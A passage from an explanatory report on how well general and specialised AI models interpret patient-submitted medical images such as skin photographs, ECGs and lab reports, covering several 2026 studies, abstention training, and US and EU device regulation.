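| Whether tiredness comes from an underactive thyroid | Weight gain, feeling cold, family history | Partly: symptoms suggest it, but the blood result confirms it |
| Whether a potassium result is dangerous | The patient can read the number out | Heavily, unless the system asks |
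| Whether a mole can be left alone | Growth, bleeding or change of colour, which an early melanoma may not have caused | Heavily |
| Whether a drug that lengthens the QT interval is safe | Fainting, other medicines, family history | Heavily, since a long interval often causes no symptoms |
| Whether chest pain needs emergency treatment | Type of pain and risk factors, which can't rule out a blocked artery | Heavily, along with blood tests |

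A model can ask a patient to read out a potassium result, but it has no equivalent question for a mole or an ECG. Models are also weakest at reading moles and ECGs, so conversation helps least with the images they are most likely to misread.

In one of AMIE's sample consultations, a 39-year-old man has had chest pain for a week, and it gets worse when he breathes deeply or presses on his ribs. The correct diagnosis is costochondritis, an inflammation of the cartilage that joins the ribs to the breastbone, and his symptoms are typical of it. When he uploads an ECG, AMIE calls eight of its features normal or regular without giving any measurements, and tells him that a normal ECG makes a heart problem less likely.

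If the tracing had shown a slight ST elevation and AMIE had missed it, his answers would probably have been the same, all pointing to the ribs. AMIE did keep acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks, among its alternatives, and it advised him to see a doctor in person. That advice would have been useful even if AMIE had misread the ECG, but how soon he needed to go would have depended on what the ECG showed.

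## Specialised readers, better images, refusal and medical device rules

Conversation can't make up for a misread mole or ECG, so developers need other remedies. They can wait for a better general model, pass the image to a specialised one, ask the patient for a better picture or train the system to decline to interpret it. Each option has some evidence, but little of it comes from photographs that patients send.

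### Waiting for better general models

Some visual skills have improved within months. In *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (October 2026), Callaghan, Gao and colleagues tested whether general models can tell if two brain scans of the same person line up. One was an MRI scan, which shows anatomy, and the other was a PET scan, which shows where a radioactive tracer collects. Researchers who combine such scans usually check the alignment by eye.

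The team took 52 correctly aligned pairs of PET and MRI scans and made a misaligned copy of each by shifting the PET scan 2.5 to 10 mm, rotating it 3.5 to 10 degrees, or both. Guessing would score 50%. The team showed the models each pair either as a see-through overlay or as outlines from the MRI drawn on the PET scan. In some runs, the prompt also included one aligned and one misaligned example.

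| Model (release in 2026) | Outlines, no examples | Outlines, two examples | Overlay, no examples | Overlay, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 50.0% | 54.8% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 58.7% | 73.1% | 75.0% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 74.0% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 97.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | 75.0% | 79.8% | 72.1% | 89.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than guessing on the outlines when given no examples. GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, scored above 85% in seven of the eight tests with artificial misalignments, which included a second set pairing two types of MRI. In the eighth, it raised no false alarms but caught only 25 of the 52 misaligned pairs, and most of the pairs it caught had large shifts.

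GPT-6 Astra also scored 80 to 90% on 40 pairs from real processing runs, 30 of which the alignment software had failed to align. Always answering "misaligned" would have scored 75% on that set, but the model again never called an aligned pair misaligned.

This is good evidence that general models are getting better at comparing shapes, and that test results can go out of date within months. It is weak evidence about how well they read skin photographs, ECGs and documents, because the study included none of these. Checking alignment takes no knowledge of disease and has only two possible answers. In Lynch's skin test, the same GPT-6 Astra chose the right diagnosis for only 42% of the lesions.

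Measuring an ECG also takes more precision than measuring a shift in the brain. A shift of 2.5 mm is about 1.5% of the brain's length of roughly 170 mm, while the 10 ms between a normal and an abnormal PR interval in the earlier worked example is 0.1% of a 10-second strip.

### The trouble with unfamiliar pictures

Specialised readers have beaten general models, Lynch's image network on suspicious skin lesions and Queen of Hearts on blocked arteries. Their weakness is unfamiliar input, which Callaghan and colleagues measured by training two smaller models, MedGemma and ResNet-18 (an image network from 2016), on the outline pictures. With the full training set of 2,143 scanning sessions, both exceeded 98%, well above GPT-6 Astra. When the team asked the same medical question using see-through overlays instead of outlines, MedGemma classified every pair as aligned.

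ECG printouts vary in the same way. Layouts, paper speeds and grid colours differ between hospitals, and a phone adds shadows and creases.

### ECG-Scan: learning from drawn printouts

In *Learning ECG Image Representations via Dual Physiological-Aware Alignments*, Pham, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare an image encoder, ECG-Scan, for this variety. They started with CLIP, a general encoder. They then used software to draw 789,511 ECG signals, which came with written reports, as printouts with varying layout, resolution and noise.

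ECG-Scan was trained to produce numbers for a picture that resembled those two existing encoders produced for the original signal and the report. A decoder also had to rebuild the voltages of all 12 leads from ECG-Scan's output, and the rebuilt leads had to roughly obey known relations, such as lead II equalling lead I plus lead III. After training, ECG-Scan needs only the picture.

The table shows average AUC across six sets of diagnostic labels, where 0.5 is chance. D-BETA is a leading model for reading ECG signals. The last two columns show results after the team trained a simple classifier on some or all of the labelled examples from each set.

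| Reader | Input | No labelled examples | 1% of examples | All examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-BETA | Original signal | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| D-BETA | Signal recovered from a picture | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| ECG-Scan | Picture | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| CLIP | Picture | – | 0.60 | 0.81 |

ECG-Scan performed nearly as well as the signal reader when it had plenty of labelled examples, even though most leads on the printouts covered only 2.5 seconds, against 10 seconds in the signal. It performed much worse than the signal reader with 1% of the examples. On one Chinese collection, its AUC was 0.71 with no labelled examples and 0.94 with all of them, so a hospital whose patients are unfamiliar to the model may need to label many of its own ECGs before using it.

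Drawing software produced every picture in these tests, as it did in training, so the results are a poor guide to how the decoder would read a photograph of a creased printout. The decoder also rebuilds 10 seconds of every lead from pictures that show much less, so part of its output can't come from the page. That is harmless as a training exercise, but the rebuilt trace should not be filed as a record of the patient's heart.

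### LEAP-LLM: keeping leads and time apart

A language model can also take in the ECG signal directly instead of a picture. In Agarwal, Shen and colleagues' *LEAP-LLM* (2026), the encoder cuts each of the 12 leads into 99 overlapping stretches that start about 100 ms apart, and labels each stretch with its lead and time. One part of the model then summarises each lead over the whole recording, and another summarises each moment across all the leads. Together they produce 111 tokens (12 + 99), compared with 2,879 for PULSE, which works from a picture. Both summaries depend on the user's question, so the model can draw on different parts of the same recording for different questions.

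The team tested LEAP-LLM on two ECG collections from outside its training data, using multiple-choice questions about abnormalities. It scored 87.9% and 90.8%, against 84.5% and 90.4% for ECG-R1. GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, scored 49.2% and 57.5%. LEAP-LLM therefore performed well on unfamiliar patients, though only with digital signals.

The team also checked whether the answers depended on the right leads. For patients with a heart attack in the lower wall of the heart, they replaced the tokens for the three leads that view that wall with average values. The model's probability for the correct answer fell by 50.5%. Replacing the leads that view the front of the heart lowered it by only 6.8%. This is better evidence of grounding than a written explanation because it shows that changing the input changes the answer. However, the benchmarks test whether a model can identify abnormalities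 but not whether it can measure intervals, so LEAP-LLM could still be as poor at measuring as ECG-R1.

Patients seldom have the digital signal from their ECG. Software can recover it from a picture, but in the ECG-Scan comparison that step lowered D-BETA's AUC from 0.92 to 0.87, even on clean drawings.

### FOLTMed: medical training for a general model

Hou, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A visual large language foundational model for medical image recognition*, trained one model for many kinds of image. They started from Google's Gemma4-31B and collected 68,946 cases from Radiopaedia and Figure 1, two websites where doctors post and discuss images. They used ChatGPT 5.2 to turn the cases into question-answer pairs, with coordinates that locate findings in the image. Three language models then checked each pair, and the team kept just over a million that all three accepted. ChatGPT 5.2 was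 one of the three, so the check was not fully independent.

The resulting model, FOLTMed, averaged 85.4% across 42 sets of multiple-choice questions about medical images. ChatGPT 5.2 averaged 82.4%, and the ordinary version of Gemma4-31B scored more than 4 points below FOLTMed. These are modest gains from a million examples, and models may be able to answer some of the questions without the image.

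Compared with its rivals, FOLTMed was weakest where it had little training data. It had trained on only 741 dermoscopy cases, and it trailed the medical model MedGemma-27B by about 2 points on that task. Hou and colleagues write that accuracy of 80 to 90%, which is typical of most of its tasks, is not enough for independent diagnosis. Outside researchers can't yet test the model because the team is withholding the data and model weights while it consults the two websites about permission.

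### A language model that calls a reader

A general model can leave the reading to a dedicated program and use the program's findings in the conversation. The evidence for this approach comes from testing the two parts separately. Dedicated programs have been better at finding abnormalities, and general models diagnosed ECGs well when Oh and colleagues gave them the correct findings.

Combining a general model with a specialised program creates new ways to fail. The general model has to choose the right program for the image, and a program limited to six skin diagnoses that don't include ringworm will still return one of the six for a photograph of ringworm. The general model may also overrule a correct finding because it doesn't fit the patient's history, as some systems did with their own readings in *ClinEdge*. A sensible design would have the general model check that the image is of a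 kind the program can handle, which is much easier than reading it. It would also show the program's finding to the user separately, so that any disagreement is visible.

### Asking for a better picture and admitting doubt

The simplest fix is often another picture, such as a wider shot of a rash, and AMIE already requests one when needed. A patient who has photographed a lab report may be able to download the original PDF, and a clinic can export an ECG at full size.

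Expressing doubt is useful if it helps the patient decide what to do next, but a percentage seldom does. In the blocked-artery study, Gemini 3 Pro's stated confidence was almost the same whether it was right or wrong. Telling the patient that the photograph is too blurred to show whether the edge is scaly would be more helpful, because the patient can take another or say whether it is.

### Training a model to decline

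Instructions alone are a crude way to make a model decline. When Ahmed and colleagues told the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B to abstain if the image didn't support the question, it still gave unsupported answers to 7% of blank or wrong images and declined 38% of valid ones.

Their alternative, a training method called TIDE, has two stages. The first adjusts the link between the vision encoder and the language model so that the model's internal representation of a question is closer to that of the right image than to those of wrong ones. The second uses 3,000 questions, each paired in turn with the right image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of another kind. The model learns to answer when given the right image and to decline when given any of the others.

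Across ten open models, the rate of unsupported answers on blank or wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The table shows averages over four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Image sent with the question | Error | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Answered anyway | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, of another kind | Answered anyway | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, of the same kind | Answered anyway | 37.5% | 24.4% |
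| Right | Declined | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The last row shows the share of valid images that Qwen declined. It varied from 3.5 to 25% between the four runs, which differed only in their random starting points. Qwen's accuracy on valid images hardly changed on average, which suggests that it would have got many of the declined questions wrong. One run of another model, InternVL3-8B, declined 44% of valid images, and its accuracy on them fell from 53% to 36%.

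Suppose an app receives 1,000 images, 10 of them blank and 10 wrong. At Qwen's average rates, training would cut unsupported answers from 9 to 2 but raise the number of valid images declined from about 25 to 145. Those 120 extra refusals may be acceptable if patients only have to take another photograph, and unacceptable if they give up. The team could also make the trained model slightly less likely to start a refusal. In one run, this cut wrongly declined images from 29% to 10% but raised unsupported answers from 6% to 10%.

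Ahmed and colleagues also found that ordinary fine-tuning, using only valid images, raised Qwen's rate of unsupported answers from 45% to 96%. Anyone who trains a general model on medical images should therefore include some images that the model should decline to interpret.

TIDE helps least when an image is of the right kind but belongs to another patient, which may be the most important mix-up in medicine. For example, a question about AV block contains nothing to show that the ECG is someone else's. A program that compares the name and date on the printout with the patient's record would be a better safeguard.

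### US rules: images, signals and text

In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends heavily on what it analyses. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, lists four conditions that decision-support software must meet to stay outside the device rules. It must not analyse a medical image or a signal pattern such as an ECG. It must work from medical information, such as symptoms or test results. It must support a health professional, not a patient. The professional must also be able to review the basis for its recommendations without relying mainly on the software.

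The guidance illustrates the line with examples, including these:

| What the software does | A device? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks possible diagnoses from an abnormality's appearance in an image | Yes | Analyses an image |
| Detects atrial fibrillation in an ECG waveform | Yes | Analyses a signal pattern |
| Suggests diagnoses to a doctor from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values | Generally no, if the doctor can review the basis | Uses medical information |
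| Combines the ST elevation stated in an ECG report with blood results to identify a possible heart attack | Yes | Gives a specific, time-critical diagnosis |
| Recommends care directly to patients | Yes | The user is not a professional |

The FDA's definition of medical images names dermatology images and includes photographs taken for other reasons once software analyses them for a medical purpose. Software that only detects the heart rate in an ECG waveform still counts as a device. But an ECG report in which a doctor has written "atrial fibrillation" is medical information, so a language model that reads the doctor's words can face lighter rules than one that reads the tracing.

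Photographed laboratory reports are harder to classify. A potassium result in an electronic record is medical information, but none of the examples involves a model that must first read the number from a photograph. The evidence suggests that this step needs its own check, because a misread digit can do as much harm as a misread ECG.

Software that counts as a medical device doesn't always need a review before sale, because the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some lower-risk software. The guidance is not binding, and its conditions depend on what the software is intended to do. It is therefore debatable how those conditions apply to a general chatbot that reads moles when asked but isn't promoted for that by its maker.

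The agency is also considering how to regulate generative AI. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper and asked for views on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that it received hundreds of comments. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, because developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools.

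The paper's framework sorts devices by how independently they act and how much a wrong output matters. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports this approach but wants the FDA to refine it.

### EU device law and the AI Act

The EU's Medical Device Regulation gives more weight to the decision that software informs. Rule 11, as adopted in 2017, places software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions in class IIa or higher. The class rises with the harm that a wrong decision could cause, and an outside body must assess software in any of these classes. A text-only tool that suggests diagnoses to doctors can therefore avoid device rules in the United States but need an outside assessment in the EU.

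The AI Act adds a second set of duties. It treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs an outside assessment under listed EU product laws. Negotiators agreed in May 2026 to keep medical devices on that list, as Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains. The duties for high-risk systems include risk management, logging, human oversight and accuracy standards.

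The same negotiations postponed those duties. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. A table by FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, shows that the start date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring, have until 2 December 2027. The Medical Device Regulation still applies to diagnostic software in the meantime.

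### How accurate each use needs to be

Anthropic's and OpenAI's technical guides don't list skin photographs or ECGs among the models' limits, so they are of little help to developers deciding which uses are safe. The FDA paper's two questions, how independently the system acts and how much an error matters, are a better starting point.

Explaining a printed report is the least demanding task for a system, because the patient still has the page to check against. To explain one result, the model must read the value, unit, range and flag correctly. At 95% accuracy per field, it gets all four right 81% of the time, and at 99%, 96% of the time. If it also repeats the row for the patient to check, 99% per field is a reasonable minimum. The best models may already reach that on clean printouts, but models fell far short of it in tests on handwritten forms and prescriptions.

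The effect of a system's advice on whether people seek care depends on whether it can encourage them to see a doctor, discourage them, or both. In an invented example, 1,000 people worry about a spot on their skin, 20 of them have melanoma, and 60% of the whole group would see a doctor anyway. The system flags half of the melanomas and a fifth of the harmless spots.

| How people use the system | Melanoma patients who see a doctor, of 20 | Others who see a doctor, of 980 |
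|---|---|---|
| No system | 12 | 588 |
| It can only add visits | 16 | 666 |
| Everyone obeys it, including when it reassures | 10 | 196 |

A system that only advises people to see a doctor can help even if its sensitivity is poor. One that also reassures people is worse than no system unless its sensitivity exceeds 60%, the share who would have seen a doctor anyway. The benefit in the middle row is probably too high, because the spots a model flags also tend to worry the people who have them. The benefit disappears if people take the absence of a warning as reassurance, so the system would have to tell them plainly that it can't confirm a mole is harmless.

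Ruling out disease demands the most. If 5% of patients with chest pain have a blocked artery, the risk that remains after a reassuring ECG reading is:

remaining risk = 5% × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ [5% × (1 − sensitivity) + 95% × specificity]

With the sensitivity and specificity ChatGPT 5.2 showed on the 36 ECGs, a reassuring answer lowers the risk from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 39. Few doctors would send a patient home on that basis. A system with a specificity of 70% would need a sensitivity of about 97% to lower the risk to 1 in 500.

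Proving such a figure also takes many more patients than most of these studies had. Even if a system missed no one, its developers would need ECGs from about 100 patients with a blocked artery to be 95% confident that its sensitivity was above 97%, and the blocked-artery study had 24.
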